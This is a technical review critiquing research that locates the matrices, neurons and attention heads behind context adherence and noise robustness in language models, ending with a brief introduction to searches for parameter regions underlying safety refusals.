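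$$p_*^j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Pr\left[\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1^j)_k>0\right],\qquad \hat p_*^j=\frac{\exp(p_*^j)}{\sum_i \exp(p_*^i)} .$$

The star stands for adherence or robustness, depending on which dataset supplies the inputs. A weight $w$ in layer $j$ then has the score

$$s_*(w)=\hat p_*^j\;\bar I_*(w)\;\bar U_*(w),$$

and a matrix receives the average score of its weights.

This factor can change the ranking only modestly. Each $p_*^j$ lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and $e$, about 2.72. The most active layer can therefore outweigh the least active by at most a factor of $e$, which requires every gate to be positive in one layer and none in the other. With averages of 0.5 and 0.3, the ratio is $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Gradients have a much stronger influence because both $\bar I$ and $\bar U$ grow in proportion to them, so doubling the gradients of a matrix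 quadruples its score.

The factor distinguishes the two behaviours even less well, because it can do so only if a layer is more active on one dataset than on the other. If a layer's average were 0.40 on the adherence data and 0.42 on the robustness data, its factor would rise by about 2% relative to a layer with no such difference. Xu and colleagues do not report these averages. The factor may mostly promote or demote a layer for both behaviours at once.

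The factor also measures activations outside the matrices it helps to rank. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues attached LoRA to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention part and froze the feed-forward part, where the activations come from. All eight LoRA matrices in a layer (an $A$ and a $B$ for each of the four) share one factor. A gate just above zero counts as much as a very large one. The inputs contain only the question and the document, so the desired answer has no effect on the factor.

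### Sorting matrices by z-score

Scores for the two behaviours may differ in scale, so Xu and colleagues standardise them. With $\mathcal{I}_*(e)$ the score of matrix $e$, and $\mu_*$ and $\sigma_*$ the mean and standard deviation over all matrices,

$$z_*(e)=\frac{\mathcal{I}_*(e)-\mu_*}{\sigma_*} .$$

A matrix with a z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average for that behaviour. The labels follow from a cut-off at 1:

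- A matrix above 1 on both behaviours is entangled.
- One above 1 on adherence and below 1 on robustness is adherence-specific.
- One above 1 on robustness and below 1 on adherence is robustness-specific.
- All remaining matrices keep their initial values during training.

Suppose a matrix has z-scores of 1.05 for adherence and 0.95 for robustness. Both are well above average and differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, yet the rule labels the matrix adherence-specific and shields it from robustness data. A matrix with scores of 3.0 and −0.5 gets the same label. If a different sample of examples raised the first matrix's robustness score to 1.01, the matrix would become entangled. If that sample also lowered its adherence score to 0.99, the matrix would be robustness-specific.

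The cut-off is 0 in one version of the paper and 1 in another. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 50% of matrices would pass the lower cut-off for a given behaviour and about 16% would pass the higher one. The appendices of both versions give the same results for the full method, so the description of the rule may have changed while the experiments stayed the same. Xu and colleagues do not compare cut-offs.

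A few extreme scores can also decide which matrices pass. If four of ten matrices score 3 and the other six score 1, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so the four high scorers have a z-score of 1.22 and pass the cut-off of 1. If one of the four scored 13 instead, the standard deviation would grow to 3.52 and the z-score of the other three would fall to 0.06, so they would lose their label even though their own scores had not changed. Scores that grow with the square of the gradient are likely to be skewed in this way.

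Like TaSL's fixed share, the rule labels some matrices "specific" even when the scores are meaningless. Llama-2-7B's 32 layers give 256 LoRA matrices. Given two independent sets of normally distributed random scores, the rule would put about 6 matrices in the entangled group and about 34 in each specific group.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the entangled matrices lie mostly in the middle and lower-middle layers, the adherence-specific ones in the middle and upper-middle layers, and the robustness-specific ones mainly near the top. Xu and colleagues connect this order with earlier studies that found copying from the input in the middle layers and factual knowledge in the higher ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat shows a similar order, with more entangled and robustness-specific matrices. Random labels would be unlikely to form bands like these, so the scores reflect something that varies with depth, but it may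 not be the capabilities themselves. Only the robustness responses begin by reporting on the context, and this difference in wording could also affect some layers more than others.

### Training each set on its own data

Before training, Xu and colleagues build a third dataset for a task they call document extraction. Each of its 12,000 examples has a question and four documents. One document contains an answer, one is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question, and two are on other topics. The model must identify a document of the requested type and restate its content. This requires judging relevance, which both behaviours need, but not choosing between a document and the model's memory.

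Let $\mathcal{L}_a$, $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the cross-entropy losses on the adherence, robustness and extraction data. The adherence-specific and robustness-specific sets minimise, respectively,

$$\mathcal{L}_{ax}=\delta\mathcal{L}_a+(1-\delta)\mathcal{L}_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{rx}=\delta\mathcal{L}_r+(1-\delta)\mathcal{L}_c,$$

with $\delta=0.5$. The entangled set minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{cx}=\delta\left(\gamma_a\mathcal{L}_a+\gamma_r\mathcal{L}_r\right)+(1-\delta)\mathcal{L}_c .$$

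The weights $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_r$ add up to 1 and come from a softmax over the set's average z-scores for the two behaviours. For example, averages of 2.0 for adherence and 1.5 for robustness give weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Although Xu and colleagues designed document extraction for the entangled set, its loss appears in all three formulas.

The division restricts which gradients reach which matrices, but every matrix is still used in every forward pass. If the adherence-specific matrices learn to copy more readily from documents, they will also copy more from irrelevant ones, unless they have learned to recognise which documents are irrelevant. The robustness loss then rises, and the robustness-specific matrices have to learn to counteract the copying. Each set therefore adapts to what the other has learned, even though neither receives the other's gradient.

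### Results on conflicting and irrelevant documents

The main test, SQuAD2.0-Eval, gives the model four documents at a time. In 2,737 cases, one of the documents contradicts the model's own answer, and the adherence score is the percentage of these cases in which the model follows that document. In 1,908 cases, none of the documents answers the question, and the robustness score is the percentage of these in which the model doesn't take an answer from them. This is the narrow definition of robustness, so abstaining also counts as robust.

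Xu and colleagues compare their method with several others, including KAFT and RAAT. Li and colleagues developed KAFT, which fine-tunes a model on a mix of relevant, contradicting and irrelevant documents. RAAT, which Fang and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to resist distracting documents. Each of the last three rows of the table gives results for Xu and colleagues' method with one part removed.

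| Training | Llama-2-7B adherence | Llama-2-7B robustness | Qwen1.5-14B adherence | Qwen1.5-14B robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.20 | 16.40 | 59.71 | 21.37 |
| KAFT | 54.15 | 18.43 | 75.55 | 28.00 |
| RAAT | 39.25 | 40.73 | 60.30 | 40.61 |
| Full method | 69.24 | 44.85 | 80.47 | 47.58 |
| Without the activation factor | 66.15 | 39.78 | 78.06 | 42.25 |
| All three sets trained on all data | 55.90 | 20.70 | 77.28 | 30.92 |
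| Without document extraction | 62.57 | 36.71 | 77.59 | 38.24 |

The full method has the best score in every column. A prompt designed to encourage adherence, used alone, raised Llama-2-7B's adherence by only about two points and lowered its robustness from 16.40 to 9.50. IRCAN, which strengthens individual neurons, also raised adherence and lowered robustness in both models.

The gains extend beyond the training source. On KNOT, a benchmark of conflicting knowledge, the full method raised Llama-2-7B from 45.09 to 67.42 on adherence and from 20.54 to 42.82 on robustness, while KAFT reached 47.09 and 22.92. Qwen1.5-14B's adherence on Chinese medical questions rose from 59.07 to 79.63 with no medical training data. The models had also learned to follow false passages without memorising their content. When Xu and colleagues asked them questions without documents, fewer than 2% of the answers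 matched the conflicting ones from training.

The full method's lead over KAFT is smaller on tests whose questions are hard for other reasons. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 43.71% before training, 58.72% after KAFT and 61.35% after the full method. On questions about facts that change over time, the figures were 20.90%, 28.70% and 31.40%. Most of the improvement on both tests came from KAFT, which is ordinary training on mixed data.

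General abilities changed little. Llama-2-7B's average over six standard benchmarks fell from 52.92 to 52.47, and its largest loss was about two points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Qwen1.5-14B's average fell from 67.85 to 67.78. Xu and colleagues had frozen the remaining matrices to protect these abilities, but they report no benchmark results for KAFT or for their own variants. A small LoRA update might have done equally little harm without selecting matrices.

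Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen1.5 from early 2024, and the untrained Llama-2-7B drew an answer from irrelevant text in more than four out of five cases. A recent model that already ignores most irrelevant text has less to gain, so it may improve less.

### Which part of the method produces the gain

The most informative row in the table is the variant that trains all three sets on all the data. It keeps the full method's located matrices and document extraction task, and drops only the rule about which data reach which set. On Llama-2-7B it scores 55.90 and 20.70, about two points above KAFT on each behaviour, so choosing matrices and adding the extraction task help little here when the training signals are mixed.

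Restoring the separation adds 13.3 points of adherence and 24.2 points of robustness, which are 53% and 85% of the full method's gains over the untrained model. On Qwen1.5-14B, separation accounts for 64% of the robustness gain but only 15% of the adherence gain, which mostly comes from mixed training alone.

Document extraction helps once the signals are separate. Removing it from the full method lowers Llama-2-7B's adherence by 6.7 points and its robustness by 8.1. Xu and colleagues take this as support for training the entangled set on the judgement that both behaviours share. But the variant removes the task from all three sets, so the result can't show that the task helps in the entangled set specifically. The task may also help because its examples contain four documents each, as the tests do, while the adherence and robustness examples contain only one.

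The activation factor adds 3.1 points of adherence and 5.1 of robustness on Llama-2-7B. Removing it lowered all twelve scores across the two models and three benchmarks, which is some evidence that the choice of matrices matters. But these scores come from one reported training result per model and condition, so they are far from independent. With about 1,900 test cases, chance variation in the questions would not usually produce a five-point difference. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, however, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

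Their tests of the smoothing factor suggest caution about such differences. With a factor of 0.85, the last 20 batches of 16 examples carry about 96% of the weight in the running average of sensitivity. With 0.15, the last two batches carry about 98%, so the average reflects roughly 32 of the 6,000 examples. At this lower setting, Llama-2-7B still reached 65.57 on adherence and 40.12 on robustness, close to the result without the activation factor. In both cases, more than 80% of the gain on each behaviour remained.

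This could mean that the same matrices score highest however noisy the scores are, so the location is stable, or that the labels change considerably and training succeeds anyway, so the exact location matters little. A count of how many matrices changed labels would distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues do not provide one. The smoothing value they adopted also performs best on these tests, which may slightly exaggerate the full method's lead over its variants.

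### Would any other division work as well?

The comparison between separate and mixed training supports the claim that separation helps. It does not show that the scores identified the right matrices, because the mixed variant changes the training rule but not the selection of matrices. Dividing the matrices at random might produce most of the gain, since each training signal would still have some matrices that the other could not overwrite.

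Xu and colleagues do not report a control that divides the matrices at random. The simplest one would shuffle the labels among the 256 matrices, keep the size of each set, and repeat the training several times. Since the located sets form bands by depth, a stricter version would shuffle only within layers, to check whether choosing the right depth is sufficient. Another test would swap the two specific sets, training the adherence-specific matrices on robustness data and the robustness-specific matrices on adherence data. The original assignment should clearly beat the shuffled and swapped ones if the labels describe real specialisation, but all of them should perform about equally well if only the division matters.

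Xu and colleagues came closest to testing whether the behaviours can change independently when they varied the ratio of adherence to robustness examples, starting from equal subsets. With the full method, increasing the share of data for one behaviour improved that behaviour and left the other stable. In the variant that trains all parameter sets on all data, improving one behaviour made the other worse.

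This is the training test from the introduction, and the full method passes it. A random division of the matrices might pass too, since it would also keep each signal away from some of them. Part of the stability could also come from the loss formulas. In the full method, the weights $\delta$, $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_r$ do not depend on how many examples each dataset has. Xu and colleagues do not specify how the mixed variant weights its data. If it simply pools the examples, a larger adherence dataset also contributes a larger share of every update, which would lower robustness even if the parameters were perfectly separable.

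### Scores for matrices that training has just added

For full fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues define a parameter unit as one of the model's own attention or feed-forward matrices. In their experiments, however, they fine-tuned both models with LoRA, so the units are the added matrices $A$ and $B$. They do not state how they initialised these, but $A$ usually starts with random values and $B$ with zeros.

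The printed algorithm computes gradients and scores during probing but has no step that updates the weights. Taken literally, with $B$ at zero, it would give all 256 matrices a score of zero and leave the z-scores undefined, because the standard deviation would also be zero. The implementation details list a learning rate for the probing run, which implies that Xu and colleagues updated the adapters while scoring them. One pass over 6,000 examples takes 375 steps, and the last 20 carry most of the weight in the final scores. The scores therefore describe adapters that have already been trained on the behaviour for most of a pass, and they depend on the order of the examples.

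Treating $A$ and $B$ as separate units is also a problem because the model uses only their product, so training one changes the effect of the other. Suppose $B$ is adherence-specific and its partner $A$ is robustness-specific. If each is a single number, with $B=0.5$ and $A=1$, the adapter adds 0.5 to the original weight. If robustness training then raises $A$ to 1.2, the adapter adds 0.6, even though $B$ is still 0.5 because the method doesn't train it on robustness data.

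If only $A$ is selected in a pair, $B$ stays at zero, so the gradient of $A$ is zero at every step. $A$ then never changes, whatever its label, unless the main training continues from the values left by the probing run. If only $B$ is selected, it can be trained while $A$ keeps its random values. Xu and colleagues do not report how many pairs received different labels, so it is unclear how much of the division took effect.

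These scores rank where a short period of training made its changes, when only the attention projections could change. They therefore also cannot locate behaviours that Llama-2-7B-Chat had before the adapters were added. That would require scoring the original model's weights or neurons.

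## Scoring single neurons for the same two behaviours

Unlike LoRA matrices, a model's neurons exist before any fine-tuning. In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a score to find feed-forward neurons that help a model follow its context, then multiplied their weights to make the model follow it more often. With NeuRIT, Lee and colleagues applied the same score to relevant and irrelevant documents separately. NeuRIT's search is the closest neuron-level counterpart to the matrix search of Xu and colleagues.

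### Scoring the change that a context makes

LLaMA-2-7B still names China as the most populous country after reading that India overtook it in 2023. To find neurons that could help in such cases, Shi and colleagues run the model twice. The first run contains only the question and gives each neuron an activation $v_q$. The second run adds the context and gives an activation $v_{cq}$. They then keep the context in the input and move the neuron's activation gradually from the first value to the second:

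$$\mathrm{Attr}(n)=(v_{cq}-v_q)\int_0^1\frac{\partial P\bigl(v_q+\alpha(v_{cq}-v_q)\bigr)}{\partial v}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the answer that the context supports. The formula is integrated gradients with the question-only activation as the baseline instead of zero, so the score estimates how much the neuron's response to the context raises $P$. For example, if a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5 when the context appears, and resetting it to 0.5 would lower the probability of "India" from 0.6 to 0.4, its score is 0.2. Shi and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

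This baseline is easier to justify than zero because the neuron actually takes that value on the same question. But a neuron with an activation of 2.0 in both runs gets a score of zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The score therefore finds neurons that respond to the context, but it can miss others that are necessary for using the context.

For each example, Shi and colleagues discard neurons that score below a threshold and list the 20 highest scorers. They count how often each neuron appears across these lists, select the 1 to 16 most frequent, and multiply their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They choose the number of neurons and the factor on validation data.

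In the main test, MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as completing "Long absent, soon" with "returned" instead of "forgotten". The context is an instruction rather than a retrieved document, so the test measures something close to adherence but not identical. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 56.1% for LLaMA-2-7B and from 20.3% to 47.8% for LLaMA-3-8B. Strengthening or removing the same number of random neurons left average accuracy over ten runs close to its original level. The neurons found by the search therefore have an unusually strong influence on whether the model follows its context.

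That influence may extend to other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the strengthened LLaMA-3-8B fell from 50.7% to 36.9% and LLaMA-2-13B from 23.1% to 12.4%. Shi and colleagues conclude that their method rarely affects general ability, and the average over six benchmarks changed by less than one point in six of the nine models they tested. But the losses in mathematics show that strengthening context-aware neurons can impair abilities well outside the behaviour used to find them. They do not prove that the neurons normally serve arithmetic, since multiplying a few weights by a large factor could disrupt a model in other ways.

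### Relevant and irrelevant documents

Lee and colleagues took 389 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. For each question, they used a search program's top-ranked document as the relevant one and a document with a relevance score of zero as the irrelevant one. They scored the neurons of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on each type of document, using the same 20 steps and 20 neurons per question as Shi and colleagues. Neurons selected for both types formed a shared group, and those selected for only one formed a relevant-specific or an irrelevant-specific group.

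The relevant documents need not contradict what the model learned, so the first list concerns the use of documents in general, including adherence as a special case. When Lee and colleagues scored the model, it saw a HotpotQA question, a document and a proposed answer, and had to reply YES if the document supported the answer and NO if it didn't, rather than answer the question itself.

Two of the published examples of this task appear to be mislabelled. In one, the question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, the proposed answer is *Arthur's Magazine*, and the irrelevant document is about autism. The correct reply is listed as YES, although the document does not support the answer. A second example with an irrelevant document has the same problem. The error may be only in the printed table, since the accompanying text describes scoring against the correct label.

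Both possibilities make the lists harder to interpret. If the experiment used YES throughout, the irrelevant list contains neurons that push the model towards a wrong reply, and some of the overlap may come from neurons that promote the word "YES" whatever the document. If it used NO for irrelevant documents, the two lists differ in target word as well as document type, so some "specific" neurons may only favour one word over the other. Pairing relevant documents with wrong proposed answers would help separate these effects, because the correct reply would then be NO even though the document was on the right topic.

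The label "relevant" is also approximate. In the same example, the document labelled "relevant" describes *Arthur's Home Magazine*, a later publication by the same editor, and cannot be used to determine which of the two magazines came first.

### 6,240 shared neurons or 30

Lee and colleagues report 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones before the final selection, with 6,240 in common. Their final groups have 100 relevant-specific, 100 irrelevant-specific and 30 shared neurons. The last column of the table gives the overlap, which is the number of shared neurons as a percentage of all neurons in the row.

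| Selection | Relevant only | Shared | Irrelevant only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,140 | 6,240 | 796 | 76% |
| Final groups | 100 | 30 | 100 | 13% |

Only the first row measures overlap, and it suggests that the model handles both types of document with largely the same neurons. The 13% in the second row, which would suggest mostly different neurons, follows from the group sizes that Lee and colleagues fixed in advance. They took the 30 most frequent of the 6,240 shared candidates as the shared group, and would have obtained the same 13% if the lists had shared 50 neurons or 7,000, provided that enough specific candidates remained. The overlap also stayed at 13% when they halved the groups to 50, 15 and 50 or doubled them to 200, 60 and 200, because they kept the proportions the same.

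The two sets of candidates overlap far more than they would by chance. LLaMA-3-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 113. But the shared prompt format, and possibly the shared target word, could account for part of the excess.

It is also unclear what the larger numbers count. The appendix calls them candidate neurons, which suggests distinct neurons selected for at least one question. But 389 questions with 20 picks each give at most 7,780 picks, so if 7,380 different neurons were picked, almost all of them would appear only once. The final groups, however, use a threshold of 130 appearances. It would take 13,000 picks for 100 neurons to reach that threshold, and the 7,780 available for one type of document are enough for at most 59.

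The numbers remain inconsistent even if the larger ones count picks instead of neurons, because 1,140 relevant-only picks could include at most eight neurons with 130 appearances each. The numbers would be consistent if Lee and colleagues had drawn both the candidates and the appearance counts from a larger pool before keeping only 20 neurons per question, but they don't describe such a step. The 76% is therefore better read as a sign of extensive sharing than as a precise estimate.

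A cut-off can change the apparent separation even without a fixed group size. The next table shows how many times each of four invented neurons appears among 389 questions for each type of document. A neuron counts as important for a type if its number of appearances reaches the cut-off.

| Neuron | Relevant | Irrelevant | Cut-off 1 | Cut-off 130 | Cut-off 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 240 | shared | shared | relevant only |
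| B | 200 | 120 | shared | relevant only | neither |
| C | 140 | 5 | shared | relevant only | neither |
| D | 90 | 160 | shared | irrelevant only | neither |

The overlap falls from 100% to 25% to zero as the cut-off rises, although the neurons stay the same. At a low cut-off, neuron C counts as shared because of five stray appearances. At the highest cut-off, neuron A looks specific to one behaviour, even though it is the most frequent neuron for both.

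Small changes in the search can also remove neurons from a list. When Shi and colleagues repeated their search on one dataset with a different prompt, a little over half of the top 300 neurons stayed the same. They see this overlap as evidence of consistency, but it also means that a neuron's absence from one list is weak evidence that it is specific to another behaviour.

### Where in the network the neurons are

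In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the relevant-specific neurons lie mainly in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 15. The irrelevant-specific and shared neurons are most common in the last three layers (29 to 31, counting from zero).

This partly agrees with Xu and colleagues' matrix-level map of Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the adherence-specific matrices also lie in lower layers than the robustness-specific ones. However, the entangled matrices lie in the middle and lower-middle layers, while the shared neurons lie near the output. Both results could be correct, since the matrix study scored additions to the attention matrices and the neuron study scored feed-forward neurons.

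The order by depth also does not hold in other models. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a close relative of the model that Xu and colleagues mapped, has 40 layers. Its irrelevant-specific neurons are prominent in layers 8 to 13, and its relevant-specific ones are highly concentrated near the end, around layers 36 and 39, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. In Mistral-7B, both groups are concentrated around the middle and again in the last three layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, both lie mostly in the upper part of the network. Lee and colleagues describe the patterns as aligned across models in their main text, but they note in the appendix that the locations vary.

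Taking the set difference may also have created part of the pattern. Shi and colleagues did not remove neurons that also respond to irrelevant text, and they found most context-aware neurons near the top of the model, especially in LLaMA-3-8B. If the 6,240 shared candidates are concentrated in the last layers, as the 30 selected ones are, removing them would remove most late-layer neurons from the relevant list. The peak at layer 15 would then show where the remaining 15% of candidates are, not where the model mainly processes relevant documents.

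Internal vectors show a related but uneven trend. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* measured how much Qwen3-8B's vectors differed between statements that agreed with the model's knowledge and statements that contradicted it. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the difference was 0.32 at layer 2, 0.23 at layer 8 and 0.66 at layer 32. Late layers may therefore produce high scores because information about a conflict is clearest there, even if earlier layers did much of the detection.

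### Neurons as pointers to layers

NeuRIT trains the model in two stages and uses the neuron groups to select which parameters to train in each. The first stage trains only the 100 irrelevant-specific neurons. The model receives a question with five irrelevant documents and learns to produce an end-of-text marker instead of an answer. The second stage trains all 230 selected neurons and every weight in the three layers with the most irrelevant-specific and shared neurons. The model receives five retrieved documents, some of which may be useful, and learns to summarise the relevant information, with summaries written by GPT-4.1-mini as training targets.

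Those three layers have about 654 million weights. The 230 neurons have about 1.9 million trainable weights in the second stage, or about 0.3% as many, and those inside the three layers would be trained anyway. The separate neuron updates therefore probably make little difference.

Lee and colleagues tested several variants on five question-answering datasets. The table gives the average percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

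| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.08 |
| Full method | 68.46 |
| No first stage | 66.38 |
| First stage only | 61.18 |
| No separate neuron updates in the second stage | 68.20 |
| No layer updates in the second stage | 61.77 |
| Neurons and layers chosen at random | 63.73 |
| Ordinary LoRA on the same summaries | 62.33 |

Removing the separate neuron updates lowers accuracy by only 0.26 points, and raises it by one point on HotpotQA. Removing the layer updates lowers accuracy by 6.69 points, to below that of the untrained model. Training the located neurons directly therefore adds very little, and their main use is to identify which layers to update. Lee and colleagues similarly describe the neurons as anchors for adaptation, though they consider the small gain from neuron updates meaningful.

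To test whether the search is useful, the paper includes a control that uses 230 random neurons, divided into groups of the same sizes, and trains the three layers where the relevant groups are densest. With 130 random neurons spread over 32 layers, each layer has about four, so chance determines which layers are trained. The control scored 63.73, which is 4.73 points below the full method. It also replaces the neurons in the first stage, so the gap doesn't come from the choice of layers alone. The paper reports only one result for this control and doesn't report how much the score varies between draws.

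The located neurons and layers did better than the random ones used as a control, but this doesn't show that neuron scores are needed to find those layers. The layers appear to be the last three, which are an obvious choice for fine-tuning because changes there don't pass through many later layers.

Lee and colleagues do not report a run that trains only the last three layers. The closest variant, which scores 68.20, trains only the selected layers in the second stage but still trains the 100 located neurons in the first. Omitting the first stage lowers the score by 2.08 points when the second stage still updates the neurons. If this loss adds to the loss from leaving the neurons out of the second stage, training only the last three layers on the summaries would score about 66.1 and achieve roughly 63% of the full method's gain. This is a guess, but it suggests that most of the gain might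 not depend on scoring neurons.

Ordinary LoRA's low score does not settle the matter either, because it could reflect too little capacity or poor settings instead of the wrong location. A better test would use Qwen2.5-14B, where irrelevant-specific neurons peak around layers 32 and 33 of 48. If training the layers with the most located neurons worked better there than training the last three, the neuron scores would have added useful information beyond depth. For that model, Lee and colleagues report only an improvement over the untrained version, from 65.35% to 67.99% on seven datasets.

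The full method improves both behaviours somewhat. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when the retrieved documents contained the answer, and from 20.4% to 25.8% when they did not. In the second case, correct answers presumably came from memory and abstentions were scored as errors, so accuracy doesn't directly measure noise robustness or the abstention that the first stage teaches.

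In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give further reasons to prefer layers to neurons. They argue that neuron-level searches are brittle because the selected neurons vary with the scoring method and the input, and that even accurately locating a part does not show how strongly it should contribute. Their method learns a factor for the feed-forward output of every layer, rather than selecting certain parts. The factor can strengthen or weaken that layer's contribution at each token.

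### Attention heads with two roles

Earlier work divided attention heads into "context heads", which promote the supplied answer, and "memory heads", which promote the remembered one. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this division and found that some of the most influential heads promote both answers.

Li, Chen and Tong gave a Gemma model three kinds of prompt about capital cities that it could name correctly. One kind asked for the capital of France without any context. Another first stated that the capital was Beijing, and the third added a persuasive paragraph about Beijing as the heart of France. They then set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measured how this changed the probabilities of Beijing, the answer supplied in the prompt, and Paris, the answer learned in training.

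Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the average probability of the supplied answer by 13 percentage points after the single false sentence, but lowered it by 17 points after the persuasive paragraph. The head therefore worked against the supplied answer in the first case and for it in the second. Head 5 in layer 13 showed the same reversal, with changes of +11 and −13 points. These were two of the four heads whose removal had most raised the probability of the supplied answer after the single sentence. A search that used only one type of conflict would have given both heads a clear label that was wrong for the other type.

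Whole layers were no more consistent. Li, Chen and Tong looked for parts whose removal made the remembered answer more likely in all three kinds of prompt. Among the 26 layers, they found six attention parts and one feed-forward part that did this, but no complete layer.

Another problem was that removing more heads did not always help more. After the persuasive paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual benefit raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, although each of the ten removals had helped by itself.

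A small theoretical model shows how one head can carry both kinds of information. It has two attention layers with one head each, and it must learn two tasks: copying a word that appeared earlier in the text, and recalling a fact about a subject. In a solution that performs both tasks perfectly, the matrix that determines what the second head writes is

$$W_{OV}=C_3\sum_k \mu(k)\,\phi(k)^\top+C_4\sum_s \mu(G(s))\,\phi(s)^\top .$$

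The vector $\phi(k)$ represents word $k$ in the input, $\mu(k)$ is the output pattern that makes the model produce that word, and $G(s)$ is the stored answer for subject $s$. The first sum copies words and the second recalls facts. Since the model adds the two sums into one matrix, a single weight usually contains part of each. Selecting individual weights could not then separate copying from recall, even though the two sums remain distinct directions.

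When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the answer depends on the strengths of the two parts. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. The model recalls the fact if

$$e^{C_2}C_4>e^{C_1}C_3 ,$$

and otherwise copies. With $C_1=2$, $C_2=1$, $C_3=1$ and $C_4=2$, copying wins by about 7.4 to 5.4. Raising $C_4$ to 3 increases the recall side to 8.2 and changes the answer, with no change in the part that copies.

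Li, Chen and Tong also show that ordinary training on both tasks can produce such a second head. Their proof assumes that the first layer has already learned its role, that word vectors are at right angles to each other, and that attention takes a simplified linear form. It therefore does not establish how common shared heads are in full-sized models.

The small model may also explain why the combinations failed. The first head helps the second find the word to copy. If copying is dominant, both look like context heads, because removing either one reduces copying. But once the first head is removed, the second switches to recall, so removing both destroys the remembered answer that the intervention was meant to promote.

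Their method for steering real models, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. It selects heads that have a consistent effect across several types of conflict, saves their outputs from an unmodified first run, and adds scaled copies of those outputs during the second run. On six sets of factual questions with persuasive false paragraphs, Gemma originally gave the remembered answer 0.2% of the time. An earlier method that removes heads raised this to 42.4%, and JuICE raised it to 73.4%. A method can therefore effectively control whether a model follows its context without relying on heads that serve only one source of information.

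This also matters for Xu and colleagues' matrix labels, because each of their units modifies all the heads in a layer. A matrix labelled "adherence-specific" may therefore affect heads that favour the document on one input and the model's memory on another.

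## Overlap between capabilities and between repeated searches

Lee and colleagues found that 76% of their candidate neurons scored highly for both relevant and irrelevant documents. To interpret this figure, we need to know how much overlap to expect between two random lists of neurons, and between two lists from separate searches for the same behaviour.

### What chance alone produces

If two searches each pick $k$ of a model's $N$ neurons at random, the lists share $k^2/N$ neurons on average, because each neuron on one list has a probability of $k/N$ of also being on the other. With 1,000 picks out of 10,000, the lists share an average of 100 neurons out of the 1,900 different neurons they contain, an overlap of 5.3%. By chance, the shared count would rarely differ from 100 by more than about 20. A count of 60 would therefore suggest that the two behaviours being searched for tend to use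 different neurons, while a count of 300 would mean that the lists share more neurons than chance would explain.

Two lists of neurons may overlap only because both come from the same layers. If two searches each pick 1,000 neurons at random from the same 2,000 in the top layers, they share 500 on average, which is 33% of the 1,500 distinct neurons picked. That is far more than if they picked at random from the whole model, although neither search identifies which neurons within those layers matter. A fairer baseline picks neurons at random but takes as many from each layer as the real lists do.

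Longer lists also overlap more by chance. If each list takes a share $f$ of all units, the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{f^2N}{2fN-f^2N}=\frac{f}{2-f} .$$

This is 0.5% when each search selects 1% of the units, 5.3% at 10% and 33% at 50%.

### Searching for the same capability twice

Most searches beat chance easily, so a more demanding test is to compare the overlap between two capabilities with the overlap between repeated searches for one capability. Suppose a search for adherence and a search for noise robustness each select 100 neurons, and 45 neurons are on both lists. Suppose also that a repeat of the adherence search, with new examples, finds only 50 of the original 100. The repeat misses 50 of the original adherence neurons and the robustness search misses 55, only five more. Most of those 55 are therefore no evidence of a difference between adherence and robustness.

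Researchers can check this by splitting each probing dataset in half and running the search on each half. If the capabilities have different parameters, those found with the two halves of the adherence data should overlap much more with each other than with those found with the robustness data. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report this comparison. Lee and colleagues did repeat their search for neurons using documents from a different search program, and the resulting model's average accuracy was 65.8% instead of 66.3%. They don't report how many neurons recurred, so it is unclear whether the second search found much the same neurons or different ones that worked about as well.

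The two lists of neurons that Shi and colleagues found with different prompts overlap by just over a third, well below the 76% overlap between the lists for relevant and irrelevant documents. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different data and list lengths, but it suggests that rewording a prompt can change a list of neurons more than changing the type of document does.

### Ten searches for safety parameters

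Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, searched repeatedly for the parameters behind safety, which here mostly means refusing harmful requests. One reason to find this "safety region" is to freeze it so that later fine-tuning can't weaken the refusals. They argue that if the region is a real property of the model, searches with different sets of harmful requests should find the same one. Earlier studies had mostly checked whether changing a region affected safety and spared other abilities, without checking whether other data would give the same region.

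They examined four methods, whose units range from single weights to whole layers:

- Wei and colleagues score single weights with either SNIP, which is weight times gradient, or Wanda, and select the top few per cent in each matrix.
- SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of matrices by how much the model's internal vectors change without them. It keeps those that rank highly across the harmful requests in a dataset.
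- NLSR trains a LoRA adapter to make the model safer, simplifies it to a lower rank, and selects the largest 20% of its weights.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

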